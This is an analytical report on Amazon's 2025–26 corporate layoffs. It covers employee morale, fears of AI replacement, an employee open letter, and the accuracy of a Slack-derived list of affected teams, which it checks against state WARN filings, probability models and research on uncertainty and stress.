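In the days after the January announcement, Seattle reporters interviewed laid-off employees and some who still had their jobs. Some described months of fear before the notices, and some described the shock of dismissal. Those who had kept their jobs talked about heavier workloads and losing faith in the company. An employee can be anxious for months and keep her job, or lose a job she loved, but coverage often describes all of these experiences as low morale.

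### Three months of waiting

According to Halverson in the Seattle Times article *Amazon cuts thousands of jobs, leaving workers feeling 'expendable'*, the October cuts shocked people who had expected a company with growing revenue to keep them. By January, the mood at Amazon's Seattle offices was closer to surrender. Some employees had spent the three months between the rounds anxious and doing extra work.

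An AWS security engineer who lost his job in January said he had been working 80 hours a week instead of 40, and that "everyone ramped up their effort". Amazon had not presented either round of layoffs as a judgement on performance, but employees did not want to give it a reason to choose them. The 80 hours is his own estimate and may reflect his worst weeks, but even 60 hours would have been half a working week extra. He attributed the hours to pressure and the fear of layoffs, so they don't show that his team was understaffed.

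A software engineer who had worked at Amazon for more than a decade told Fu, in *Amazon laid-off workers face stagnant job market in Seattle*, that he and his colleagues had commiserated about layoff anxiety on Slack just days before he lost his job. They had probably seen the reports of 22 January by then. His account is good evidence of anxiety before the notices because he described what he and his colleagues did at the time, not only how he felt afterwards.

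Employees also shared information on Blind, a site where people post anonymously after verifying their employer with a work email address. Blind's number of Amazon users has more than doubled since the end of 2021, as has its number of Google users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The morale of tech workers is plunging as layoffs mount* (2026), first published in The New York Times. One current and one former Amazon employee said that colleagues mentioned Blind so often on Slack and similar channels that managers sometimes responded to its rumours.

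Laura Close, who runs a career coaching firm in Seattle, told Fu that enquiries from Amazon employees had risen 36% over the past eight weeks. That period began in early December, so most of the enquiries probably came before the January notices. But people who lost their jobs in October could stay on the payroll until late January, and Close may have counted them as Amazon employees. The figure probably mixes people who feared a layoff with people who had already been laid off. It also comes without a starting number, and a rise from 11 enquiries to 15 would be 36%.

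Axios' *January layoffs shake Seattle tech sector* reported that Expedia, Meta and Zillow were also cutting jobs in the Seattle area in January 2026. An Amazon engineer could reasonably worry about losing her job and about how long it would take to find another.

### After the notices

The security engineer learned from an email that he had lost his job. He had checked his email after his phone prompted him at 3 a.m. to re-enter his Amazon account password and the password did not work.

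The engineer who had shared his worries on Slack immediately lost access to his work computer. "It's like you're totally isolated and there's no one you can talk ..." he told Fu. In October, laid-off employees posted outside the company, listing their level, location, organisation and years of service in a long Reddit thread, according to GeekWire's *Amazon layoffs reaction* (2025).

By Wednesday morning, both engineers knew they had lost their jobs, and both described their distress. The second man said he was also distressed at being cut off and having to look for work in a market he called "dire". He asked the newspaper not to name him because he still planned to apply to other teams at Amazon.

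Close told Fu that her clients used to find a job in four to nine months and now needed 12 to 18. Amazon's 90 days on the payroll would cover at most a quarter of such a search, and severance pay depended on how long a person had worked there. She said that when the money ran out, some people sold stock they had meant to keep for retirement or took out second mortgages.

Several employees also said they had loved working at Amazon. The security engineer told Halverson that in 30 years he had never worked anywhere like AWS, and that he did not "regret for a minute" working there. Others talked about the difficult problems they solved and the people they worked with. Matt McClain, a workforce planner who lost his job in October, told Nickelsburg he was grateful for his time at the company. He defended its pandemic hiring, saying Amazon had hired the people it needed at the time and later needed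 fewer.

One AWS engineer called his January layoff a blessing in disguise, according to The Next Web's *Amazon has cut 57,000 jobs*, which draws on CNBC's reporting. His reasons were Amazon's rules on working from the office and the pressure to use AI.

### The people who stayed

A software engineer still at Amazon told Halverson that the company treated its staff as "completely expendable". In October, someone who had thought of themselves as a top performer had also used the word "expendable", in the post that GeekWire took its headline from. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in April 2026 a former employee asked on Blind what the point of a good performance review was if Amazon could lay you off anyway. Of the three, only the engineer's comment is direct evidence of morale among people who kept their jobs.

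Business Insider interviewed 12 current and former employees in the spring and found that layoffs had affected them more than any other change. Remaining staff were anxious and faced stricter performance reviews, according to Shopifreaks' *Business Insider interviewed 12 Amazon employees* (2026), a summary of the article. The Next Web reported that by July, employees were describing heavier workloads and a worse work-life balance because fewer people were covering the same work. The security engineer had worked 80-hour weeks for a different reason, largely out of fear, and had done so before the January cuts.

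The cuts would have created much more extra work for some teams than for others. If the 30,000 people who lost their jobs had each worked 40 hours a week, and the remaining 320,000 or so corporate employees had shared their work equally, each would have had less than four extra hours a week. But if a team of ten lost four people and dropped none of its work, the other six would go from 40 hours a week to almost 67. Employees who complained of impossible workloads may therefore have been right about their own teams, even if most teams had much less extra work.

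Morale was a problem before these cuts. Fortune (2023) reported that it had suffered at Amazon's headquarters after the previous 27,000 layoffs, while the company was also ordering most office staff back for at least three days a week. In September 2024, Jassy raised that to five days. Blind polled 2,585 verified Amazon employees a day later, and 73% said they were considering quitting, according to Fortune (2024). That figure may overstate discontent, since people were presumably angriest that day and angry employees had more reason to answer.

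Fortune (2026) called it an open question whether staff would believe Galetti's assurance that Amazon did not plan broad reductions every few months. It cited research by Glassdoor, an employer review site, which found that workers in general had become very sceptical of their leaders. Later rounds in 2026 were much smaller, so her statement has held up if "broad" means thousands of jobs. But employees could not assume their jobs were safe during a busy week, because the October cuts came during one of Amazon's big sales, as Bishop reported, and the December ones during AWS's annual conference, according to Betz.

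### The fear of training a replacement

Amazon's layoffs left the remaining employees with more to do, as layoffs have at many companies. Some also thought they were helping to make themselves unnecessary.

The engineer who felt expendable said that AI helped with repetitive tasks and could speed up her work when it did not need correcting. But she told Halverson that employees were making the models better every day, and that Amazon was using workers' data to train AI and then "taking them out of the company". Amazon had told the engineer who lost access to his computer to document his use of AI constantly and estimate how much money it saved, and he wondered whether he had been helping the company eliminate his own job.

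Her fear depends on how Amazon trains its models. Employees believed that their everyday use of the AI tools improved the tools, but the coverage does not establish that Amazon trains models on records of that use. His fear applies even if Amazon does no such training. If five engineers each report that an AI tool saves them one day a week, their manager can add up the five days and conclude that four engineers would be enough.

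An employee could believe Jassy's denial that AI was replacing laid-off staff and still be afraid, because he was talking about jobs already cut. In a June 2025 message, he had predicted that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in others, and an engineer documenting her AI savings could not know which group her job was in.

Two senior employees told Nickelsburg that managers expected staff to use AI to make up for lost colleagues. They shared screenshots of a dashboard that managers allegedly used to track how often people used the tools. The two employees expected these numbers to count in performance reviews, but an Amazon spokesperson said the company did not consider AI usage in its evaluation process. Both accounts could be accurate, because a manager who looks at the dashboard every week might form an opinion of the employees who use AI least, even if the review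 form has no question about AI.

Some employees used MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, to automate unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using AI more, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). This is risky for anyone worried about being replaced by AI, because it makes AI look more useful than it is.

In June 2026, 404 Media's *'Sloppenheimer'* described a Slack channel where employees shared memes about Amazon's AI, called its output "slop" and commiserated over a faulty coding product. People who join a channel to mock the tools are not a representative sample of staff, and people also joke about software at companies they like. The memes are better evidence of contempt for the tools than of fear. Employees can think a tool is bad and still fear being replaced by it, because a manager can cut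 a job based on what the tool is supposed to do.

Other employees liked the AI tools. Andrew Z. Chen, a software engineer, told Business Insider that he could no longer imagine a workday without them, according to Shopifreaks. But a former product manager in Los Angeles said that people had adopted AI more from fear of becoming irrelevant than from excitement.

Employees also objected to Amazon cutting jobs while it spent heavily on data centres. Andy Challenger, of the coaching firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, told Nickelsburg that tech companies were under pressure to make cuts because of their investments, but that it was much less clear whether they were replacing jobs with AI. Amazon had projected capital spending of about $125 billion for 2025 and planned $200 billion for 2026. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $300,000 a year (an assumed figure that may be high), cutting them would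 save $9 billion a year, enough to cover about an eighth of the $75 billion increase.

### The employees' open letter

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ), a worker advocacy group formed in late 2018 out of concern about climate change, issued a statement on the day of the January announcement. Halverson reported in *Amazon's AI push raises employee climate, layoff concerns* that, according to employees cited in the statement, "Earth's Best Employer", Amazon's phrase for what it aims to be, was becoming "a career dead-end". The group said the layoffs had damaged morale and quoted anonymous employees who no longer saw a long-term future at the company, according to GeekWire.

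Those quotes are evidence of low morale among people who stayed, but they don't show how many employees agreed. AECJ, which was already campaigning against Amazon's approach to AI, chose the quotes.

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ) published its open letter to Jassy and his senior team in late November 2025, between the two rounds of layoffs (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). An early copy from the group had 1,039 employee signatures, and a later one had 1,235, plus 4,034 from people outside the company. GeekWire reported more than 1,200 employee signatures on the day of the January announcement, so the January cuts cannot explain much of the increase.

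The letter complains that Amazon expects more output on shorter timelines while investing little in employees' careers, and accuses the company of "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". It asks for working groups of non-managers with a real say in how their organisations use AI, including "how or if AI-related layoffs or headcount freezes are implemented". It does not ask Amazon to stop all layoffs or to name the affected teams. Amazon could argue that such groups would have had no say in the January round, since Jassy says AI did not replace the people who lost their jobs.

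The letter's other demands concern clean energy, surveillance, military uses of AI and deportation. Some employees who feared for their jobs may have refused to sign because they disagreed with one of these demands or did not want to risk annoying Amazon. Others may have signed mainly because of the climate. The signers include warehouse workers, delivery drivers and Whole Foods cashiers. Even if all 1,235 had been corporate employees, they would have made up only about one in 280 of Amazon's corporate workforce.

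Amazon told Paoli that the letter's claim about abandoned climate goals was "categorically false". Its spokesperson pointed to Galetti's October memo when asked about job cuts and AI.

In June 2026 three Amazon employees called for tighter regulation of data centres at a Seattle City Council committee hearing. Two of them were Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand, both engineers and AECJ members (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Big Tech is desperate'*). Schloesser contrasted Amazon's spending with its 30,000 layoffs and proposed taxing tech companies for each large layoff to fund city jobs. Amazon replied that it respected its colleagues' right to voice their opinions. Criticising an employer in public under one's own name takes more nerve than signing a letter by job title, but the two engineers were also activists, and the hearing was about data centres.

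### How representative the accounts are

The interviews cover perhaps two dozen people out of about 350,000. Most of them understandably spoke anonymously, because they feared for their jobs or were looking for new ones, so readers cannot check who they were. People with a grievance are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But separate news organisations heard similar complaints about pressure and AI, and 30,000 layoffs in three months probably frightened many more people than those interviewed.

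Nobody appears to have published a survey of corporate employees from January 2026, which would be much better evidence. Amazon told The New York Times that its internal ratings of employee mood had remained consistent over the past eight years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That period includes the return to the office, the 2022–23 layoffs and both recent rounds of layoffs.

The steady ratings have several possible explanations. Morale may have held up better than the interviews suggest. Employees may also give safe answers. Amazon surveys its staff daily through a tool called Connections, and Fortune (2024) reported that employees did not always answer candidly. The ratings may also cover the whole workforce, of which corporate employees make up only about 22%. If so, a ten-point fall among corporate employees would lower the overall score by about two points. People who have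 left also stop answering, so the ratings would miss most of the distress after dismissal.

Outside surveys are less helpful. After Microsoft's layoffs in May 2025, 47% of the 3,543 US professionals surveyed by Blind expected to lose their jobs within a year, according to The Hans India's *Nearly Half of US Professionals Fear Job Loss After Microsoft Layoffs*. The survey came months before Amazon's October cuts, and it suggests that a good deal of job insecurity at Amazon would have been normal among Blind users.

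On Comparably, a site where employees rate their employers, 42% of Amazon respondents were concerned about layoffs and 58% were not. The result is undated. The text beside it suggests that people may not need to worry about mass layoffs at Amazon, so it is probably either old or automatically generated.

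## How accurate the list was

A list of affected teams can be accurate in three senses: the teams on it lost people, it includes most of the teams that did, and employees can learn something about their own risk from seeing their team on it. A list can be accurate in one sense but not the others. For example, a list that named only "AWS" on 28 January would have been correct, but it would have left out Alexa and Prime Video, and an AWS engineer would have learned almost nothing from it.

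There is enough evidence to judge several entries on the Pippin list, but much less about which teams it missed and almost none about what share of each team lost their jobs.

### Checking the entries

The best evidence comes from Business Insider, which wrote, in a passage that Briefly quotes, that it had "independently reviewed" internal messages about layoffs within Bedrock, Redshift, ProServe, the Prime subscription service and Delivery Experience. If a reporter found real messages about layoffs in those five groups, Pippin probably did not invent their names or mistake a worried question for news.

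The review protects less well against mistakes by the employees themselves. Business Insider and Pippin both relied on what Amazon staff had written to each other, possibly in the same Slack messages. If an employee wrongly posted that ProServe had lost people, a reporter and a language model could both have repeated the error. But "internal messages" might also include emails from managers, and a manager's email telling his team about its losses would be much better evidence than a colleague's post.

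Business Insider found messages supporting five entries on the list, but that doesn't give an accuracy rate, because Business Insider may have tried to check only those five or, say, 25.

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026) repeats Reuters' findings of 28 January, including cuts in several AWS units and in last-mile delivery. This does little to confirm that Bedrock, Redshift and ProServe were affected, because AWS has many other units. It is stronger evidence for Delivery Experience, which works on last-mile delivery. Reuters had also seen accounts from people in Alexa, which was on the list according to The Hans India. But Reuters, like Pippin, used employees' messages and posts, so some of their evidence may overlap.

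Reuters' report of 22 January came out before the Slack messages were written, so its sources could not have relied on them. The sources expected cuts in retail and PXT, which fits the list's entries for retail functions and "people experience groups". Their evidence is more independent, but it concerns Amazon's plans and names only whole divisions.

Amazon itself confirmed little more to CRN than that some AWS employees had lost their jobs.

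### The Washington filing

Amazon's notice to Washington state is the most detailed official record of the January cuts available to the public. Amazon filed it on 30 January, according to Dailyfly, and the state released it the following Monday, 2 February. Anyone who wanted to compare it with the Pippin list therefore had to wait about five days.

The notice covers 2,198 employees. GeekWire reported that more than 1,400 worked in Seattle and more than 600 in nearby Bellevue. Amazon has more than 50,000 corporate employees in the Seattle region, so the cuts affected at most about 4.4% of them, very close to the company-wide average.

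Software development had the largest share of the jobs, and more than half of the cuts were in core product and engineering organisations. The rest were in areas such as sales, marketing, infrastructure, design and human resources. GeekWire also noticed many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams, and took them as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of management. In October, Amazon had laid off 2,303 people in the state. Software engineers were the largest group then too, but that round more heavily affected legal, tax and ad sales jobs, which are largely absent from the January list.

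CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* lists the job titles in more detail. Hundreds of those laid off were software development engineers at grades I, II and III. Others were data engineers, security engineers, economists, applied scientists, research scientists and designers. The senior employees included directors of finance, software development and research science.

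None of this identifies a team. An engineer who works on Redshift and one who works on Prime Video can both have the title "software development engineer II", so the Washington filing is compatible with almost any list of technical teams. Ad sales jobs are largely missing from the filing, although Reuters heard from advertising employees about the January cuts. The filing could still include cuts in advertising, because an engineer who writes software for that business appears in it as a software engineer.

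A few job titles give a clearer indication of which teams lost staff. CRN found that the dozens of support staff who lost their jobs included HR assistants, who probably worked in PXT. It also found solutions architects among those laid off. They typically help customers plan their use of cloud services, so many of them probably worked for AWS. These titles support the broadest entries on the list, which were already the least in doubt.

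### Notices in other states

Amazon also filed notices in California, where more than 1,000 corporate employees at 27 offices were losing their jobs, according to Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices*, a summary of SFGATE's reporting. The notices for several offices listed dozens of software development engineers. Briefly's *Amazon eliminating 700-plus Bay Area jobs* lists 769 cuts in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 272 in Sunnyvale, 233 in Santa Clara, 103 in San Francisco, 89 in East Palo Alto and 72 in Mountain View. Another 256 were in Southern California, according to Particle.news's *WARN Filings Pinpoint Amazon Layoffs With 2,198 in Washington*.

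That makes 1,025 people, or an average of 38 per office. If Amazon had closed an office, outsiders could have worked out that every team there was affected, but it announced no closures in the California notices. A group of 38 people in an office could come from one team or from 30.

The same format works much better for a shop or a warehouse. In a separate letter to Virginia on 28 January about sites it was closing, Amazon (2026) gave each site's address and the number of people affected, such as about 165 at one site in Alexandria. The letter also listed job titles but not teams, which readers did not need to know because everyone at those sites was affected.

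Layoff Alert's *Amazon Layoffs - WARN Act Notices* lists 240 layoffs in New Jersey and 135 in New York City, effective 28 April, the same date as Washington's. With those in Washington and California, the total is 3,598 people, or about 22% of the 16,000. The rest worked in other states, in other countries or at sites with too few layoffs to require a notice. The 3,598 were due to leave, but some may have stayed by finding another job at Amazon.

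Amazon does not appear to have confirmed the January cuts team by team since then. The evidence for each reported entry follows.

| Entry | Evidence besides the list | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Redshift, ProServe | Business Insider's review of messages; AWS confirmed cuts, but not where | Probably right |
| Prime subscription service | Business Insider's review of messages | Probably right |
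| Delivery Experience | Business Insider's review; Reuters on last-mile delivery | Probably right, with the best support |
| Alexa | Employees' accounts seen by Reuters | Probably right, but broad |
| Database and networking teams | Reuters on several AWS units | Plausible, but nobody has confirmed a particular team |
| Retail functions | Reuters' sources on Amazon's plans | Plausible, but very broad |
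| People experience groups | Reuters' sources on Amazon's plans; HR titles in Washington | Probably right, but very broad |

None of these entries is known to be wrong, but it would be very hard to prove one wrong from public information. Amazon has not published a list of teams that lost nobody, and a notice that contains only job titles does not show which teams were unaffected.

### How often a random list would be right

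An entry can be correct and still tell readers very little, because in a large enough layoff almost every large group loses someone. If each corporate employee had independently had a 4.6% chance of losing her job, the company-wide rate, she would have had a 95.4% chance of keeping it. A team of *n* people would then have lost at least one person with probability

$$1 - 0.954^n.$$

A team of ten would have had a 37% chance of losing at least one person, a team of 15 about a 50% chance, and a team of 50 a 90% chance. A group of 200 would have been almost certain to lose someone.

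Real cuts are not independent, because a company may cancel a project and lay off most of the people on it while leaving other teams alone. Suppose that Amazon had made cuts in only one in five of its ten-person teams, chosen at random, and that each person in those teams had a 23% chance of losing her job. The company-wide rate would still be 4.6%.

| Size of group | Chance of losing someone if cuts are independent | Chance if cuts fall on one in five ten-person teams |
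|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 19% |
| 50 | 90% | 64% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% |

Clustering halves the chance that a team of ten lost anyone but barely changes it for a group of 200, which contains 20 such teams. If Amazon had instead spared four in five of its 200-person groups completely, a random group of that size would have had only a 20% chance of losing anyone. The actual pattern is unknown. Accounts from many parts of the company, and cuts at 27 offices in California alone, suggest that the layoffs were fairly widespread, but Amazon could still have spared some large groups.

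By either set of figures in the table, someone who named 20 groups of 200 people at random would probably have got at least 19 right. "Retail functions" must cover far more than 200 people, and so must "people experience groups", since PXT alone had more than 10,000 staff. Those entries would very likely have been correct whatever Pippin had done, so their accuracy is no evidence that it read the messages well.

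The Hans India treats the list's breadth as a sign of how widespread the uncertainty had become. But widespread cuts would produce a broad list even if everyone on Slack knew exactly what had happened.

Pippin's entries for small teams would test it better. Of 20 ten-person teams picked at random, about seven would have lost people under the independent model and about four under the clustered one. If the list had named 20 such teams and 18 of them had lost people, it would have been very informative. The published accounts mention "various database and networking teams", which might include small teams, but they do not name the teams.

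### What an entry meant for one employee's risk

Even a correct entry could not tell an employee her own chance of losing her job, which is probably what she would have wanted to know if she saw her team on the list. A group of 200 that loses two people has cut 1% of its staff, well below Amazon's average, while one that loses 60 has cut 30%. A plain list would show only the group's name in either case.

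An employee who learned from her team's entry only that the team had lost at least one member could calculate her own risk by dividing 4.6% by the team's chance of losing anyone. This works because everyone who loses her job belongs to a team that has lost someone. Under the independent model, her risk rises from 4.6% to about 12% in a team of ten and to 5% in a team of 50, and stays at 4.6% in a group of 200. With the clustered cuts, the figures are about 25%, 7% and 4.6%. An entry for a small team could therefore be good reason for alarm, but an entry for a large one should not have changed anyone's estimate much.

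These figures apply to an employee who does not yet know whether she has a layoff notice. Most employees in the US probably knew by the time the list appeared. AWS, for example, notified the vast majority of its affected employees on 28 January, according to CRN.

The list could have mattered more to employees in countries where Amazon still had to consult their representatives. A database engineer in Berlin might have had weeks to wait, so news of cuts to her team in Seattle would have been relevant. But she would also have needed to know whether Amazon planned to cut the team in Germany, which US colleagues posting about their own notices could not have told her.

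To work out the risk for each team, someone would need to know how many people were on it, how many lost their jobs and which countries they worked in. Amazon must have had this information to carry out the layoffs, but it has not released it.

### Which teams the list missed

The list probably had much higher precision than recall. Precision is the share of entries that are correct, and recall is the share of affected teams that appear on the list. For example, if 36 of a list's 40 entries are correct, its precision is 90%, but if 400 teams lost people, its recall is only 9%.

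Amazon's layoffs probably affected far more than 400 small teams. If each affected team lost four people on average, 16,000 job cuts would be spread over 4,000 teams. A list of 4,000 teams would be of little use as a Slack post, so a readable list must either leave out most of the small teams or combine them into large groups. Combining them accounts for more of the affected teams, because "Alexa" covers every team in Alexa, but makes the entries less informative.

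The most obvious possible omissions are Prime Video and advertising, but the evidence that Pippin missed them is very weak. Reuters found signs of cuts in both, and Briefly and The Hans India mention neither among the list's entries. However, both outlets were summarising a list that Business Insider had already shortened, so the employee may well have included the two teams in the original post.

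Because the list summarized that day's messages, it could not include any team in Europe whose members had not been notified yet. It was also likely to miss teams whose members had lost access to Slack or did not post in channels the employee could read.

Measuring recall would require the original list and a complete record of the teams that lost people. The Washington notice could supply part of that record, because Amazon had to give the state the names of the affected employees, and someone with access to an Amazon staff directory from January 2026 could match those names to teams. That would be enough to confirm many entries, but not to show that an entry was wrong, because the 2,198 people in the notice were about 14% of those who lost their jobs, and a team that lost nobody in Washington might have lost people elsewhere.

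## Whether naming the teams would have reduced the anxiety

Naming the affected teams might have reduced employees' anxiety by telling them more about whether they would lose their jobs. Psychologists have good evidence that uncertainty is stressful, at least in the laboratory. It is less clear that a list of teams would have removed much uncertainty, or that employees would have felt better if it had.

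### Uncertainty and electric shocks

In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues repeatedly showed 45 people one of two rocks on a screen and asked them to guess whether there was a snake underneath. Participants received a painful electric shock to the left hand whenever there was a snake, whatever they had guessed. The researchers changed the odds every 26 to 38 trials of the 320-trial session, so participants had to keep relearning them.

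Participants rated their stress every few trials, and the researchers also recorded skin conductance (a measure of sweating) and pupil size. Stress tended to be highest when a participant thought a shock was 50% likely. Allowing for the shocks she had just had, she was less stressed when she was nearly sure that another was coming. If *p* is her own estimate of the chance of a shock, the measure of uncertainty that best matched her stress was

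$$p(1-p),$$

which is zero when she is sure either way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 50%.

The experiment separated this "irreducible" uncertainty from two other kinds, and all three have counterparts in a layoff. An engineer may know that one in ten people on her team will lose their jobs but not whether she will be one of them (irreducible uncertainty). She may not know whether the figure is one in ten or one in a hundred (estimation uncertainty), or whether the company will change the odds with another round in the spring (volatility uncertainty). Irreducible uncertainty predicted participants' stress better than the other two, though it was the best predictor for only an estimated 41% of people.

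A list of affected teams mostly helps an engineer estimate her odds of being laid off. Unless her team is missing from the list or everyone on it is being cut, she still doesn't know whether she will lose her job.

The electric shocks were brief, and the volunteers knew they could go home afterwards. Someone who knows she will lose her job may spend a year looking for another, so she may be no calmer than a colleague who is still guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that waiting is stressful than that bad news is a relief. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* also found stronger reactions to an uncertain stressor than to a standard laboratory one that uses cold water, but the two stressors also differed in other ways.

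Participants' own estimates predicted their stress better than the true odds did. If the same is true of job insecurity, an Amazon employee who thought she had a 40% chance of losing her job would have felt the stress of a 40% risk, even though the average risk in January was 4.6%. Information could then have helped her a great deal just by correcting her estimate.

### Telling staff more during a merger

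Research on company mergers is closer to Amazon's situation, because employees in a merger also spend months wondering whether they will keep their jobs. Schweiger and DeNisi (1991) ran a field experiment at a company that had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", a program of frank communication about what was going to happen, while those at another plant received limited information. The preview reduced the merger's harmful effects on employees for the rest of the study, and some measures returned to about where they had been before the announcement.

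That is encouraging for anyone who wants employers to be more open, but there were only two plants, so a better manager or a quieter month at one of them could explain some of the difference. The preview was also a continuing program, so the result does not show how much a single list would help.

*The impact of change process and context on change reactions and turnover*, which followed employees through another merger, found that anxiety fell as employees attended more formal information sessions. Those who thought the information was of high quality were also less anxious. As far as the results show, employees were not assigned to the sessions at random. Part of the pattern may therefore exist because employees who were already calm found it easier to attend and to think well of the information.

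*Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition* (Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce, 2004) reports three surveys of pilots, taken while another airline was taking over their employer. The surveys drew 140, 126 and 104 responses. Communication helped to reduce the pilots' uncertainty and also predicted their emotional reactions.

Reducing uncertainty may not reduce distress, though, because the news can be bad. A pilot who learns that she will have worse routes after the takeover is less uncertain but has more reason to be unhappy. Similarly, a Redshift engineer who read that Amazon had cut a third of her team would know more but would probably sleep worse.

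Angwin, Mellahi and colleagues (2014) describe "more communication is better" as a rule of thumb in merger research, but note that different types of communication may affect employees quite differently. According to an account of merger research from the University of Kentucky, the more employees worried, the more likely they were to leave. The account suggests that senior managers should not rely on videos and town halls. Instead, managers at every level should meet with their subordinates to discuss how the merger will affect their jobs. A company-wide list of teams is more like a town hall than one of these meetings, because it doesn't give employees information about themselves.

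### Relief outside the team, alarm inside it

Naming the affected teams would reassure employees on other teams but alarm everyone on the named ones, most of whom may be keeping their jobs. Whether this would reduce anxiety overall depends on how people's worry grows with their risk of being laid off.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees in 100 teams of ten and is cutting 46 jobs, the same 4.6% share as Amazon. All the cuts fall on 20 teams. If the company announces only the total, everyone has a 4.6% risk. If it names the 20 teams, 800 people learn that they are safe and the other 200 learn that their risk is 23%. Of those 200, 154 will keep their jobs.

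The formula from the shock experiment gives a rough way to compare the announcements. The last column of the table shows the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for all 1,000 employees, assuming each judges her own risk correctly.

| What the company discloses | What employees know | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The total only | All 1,000 have a 4.6% risk | 44 |
| The affected teams | 800 are safe; 200 have a 23% risk | 35 |
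| Each person's own result, all at once | 954 are safe; 46 have lost their jobs | 0 |

Naming the teams reduces total uncertainty by about a fifth, but it quadruples the uncertainty of each person on a named team, from 0.044 to 0.177. This leaves employees as a group somewhat better off, but makes the 200 people on those teams much worse off until they hear about their own jobs.

Even that modest gain depends on the formula relating worry to risk. If worry rose in proportion to risk, naming the teams would make no difference overall, because 200 people at 23% have the same total risk as 1,000 people at 4.6%. If people tend to ignore a 4.6% risk but worry a lot about a 23% risk, naming the teams would increase the total worry. Nobody seems to have measured how Amazon's employees respond to such risks, and they probably differ from one another.

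The calculation changes if employees overestimate their risk at first. If all 1,000 believed they had a 30% chance of losing their jobs, total uncertainty would be 210. Convincing them that the true average was 4.6% would reduce it to 44, and naming the teams would then reduce it to 35. About 95% of the reduction would come from learning the average risk.

Amazon could easily have published that percentage. Instead, employees had to work out the "one in 22" from an old workforce figure, and many were probably too upset to do so. A percentage for each division would have been even better, and would not have singled out any small team.

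The gain from naming teams also depends on their size. The example uses teams of ten, but the gain almost disappears for groups of several hundred, because nearly every group that large would have lost someone. If a company closes a whole team, its members learn as much from seeing its name as from a personal notice, and none of them worries needlessly.

Telling each person her own result removes all uncertainty about that round, but not the distress. The zero for uncertainty in the table includes 46 people who have just lost their jobs, and the employees who described being locked out of their computers had no doubt that they had lost theirs.

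### When the information would have helped

Amazon notified most affected US employees individually on 28 January. By that evening, a list of affected teams could not have told most of the others much about their own jobs if they knew that all the notices had gone out, but many did not know this. An employee who had received no notice by 9 a.m. could not tell whether she would keep her job or be notified later. A message saying "if you have not heard from us by noon, you are keeping your job" would have helped her more than a list of teams. AWS came close to saying this when it reported in a memo that it had finished notifying people in the US and Canada.

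She might still have wanted the team names so she could work out which colleagues to call and which projects had lost the people she depended on. Those are good reasons to publish a list, but they have more to do with managing the following week than with fear for her own job.

The objection that naming teams would cause alarm is strongest for employees in countries where Amazon had to consult their representatives. If Amazon had named a database team in January and taken until March to decide which of its members in Dublin would lose their jobs, those members would have spent weeks knowing they were at higher risk. Silence would also have caused them some anxiety, because they could read about their American colleagues on Slack.

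The longest wait was the three months between the two rounds, when one security engineer was working 80 hours a week. Amazon could not have named the teams it would cut in January, because some managers had not yet decided. It might instead have named the many teams that had finished their changes in October. If it had done so at the time, their members could have worried little that winter.

Naming the finished teams would have been worse for employees on the other teams. If half of the corporate employees had been on finished teams, the other half would have faced a risk of about 9% and spent three months knowing they were still at risk. Amazon would also have had less freedom to change its plans. Still, managers who had chosen to postpone their cuts already knew which half their teams were in, and naming the teams would at least have alarmed only people with a reason to worry.

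### Units without numbers: the later cuts of 2026

In its later rounds of 2026, Amazon named parts of the company but gave no exact total.

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon confirmed | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | "Some roles" in its AGI organisation | Not disclosed |
| 7 October | A small number, mainly in Stores | Fewer than 1,000, according to a Reuters source |
| 28 October | A small number in devices and services | About 250, according to press reports |
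| 1 December | A relatively small number in books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | Fewer than 1,000, according to a Reuters source |

Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Stores as the unit that oversees Amazon's main shopping site. Three weeks later the company cut jobs in devices, mostly in software development, according to Quasim's *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (2026). Employees there learned of the cuts by text and email early that morning. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the cuts in December after Reuters asked about them.

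The December total may have been well below 1,000. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) cites a GeekWire estimate of a few hundred and notes that Amazon had published no breakdown by unit. James's *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (2026) puts the cuts in the stores team at about 300.

Someone at AWS who read "mainly in Stores" could be nearly sure their job was safe, and the phrase was more reassuring than anything in Galetti's January memo. It was much less useful to someone in Stores, who knew that Amazon had cut what it called a "small" number of jobs in a very large unit. That suggested a low risk, but she could not calculate it.

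Amazon had named only the unit, so employees in Stores turned to Slack to find out which part of it was affected, as their colleagues had in January. According to Deccan Chronicle, some of those affected contacted Reuters and shared posts from internal Slack channels that pointed to customer service and selling partner services. Three days after the announcement, the effect on Amazon's home city was still unclear, according to the headline of KIRO 7's *Amazon layoffs hit hundreds in retail; Seattle impact unclear* (2026).

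Naming a small team can also raise doubts about the future of its product, as happened with the December round. Stephanie Frey, an engineering manager, posted that the cuts included the entire engineering team at Goodreads, Amazon's book review website. The trade publication Publishers Marketplace reported her post, and the writer Jason Sanford pointed it out on Bluesky. Camestros Felapton (2026) then wondered about the site's future in the blog post *Is this the beginning of the end for Goodreads?*

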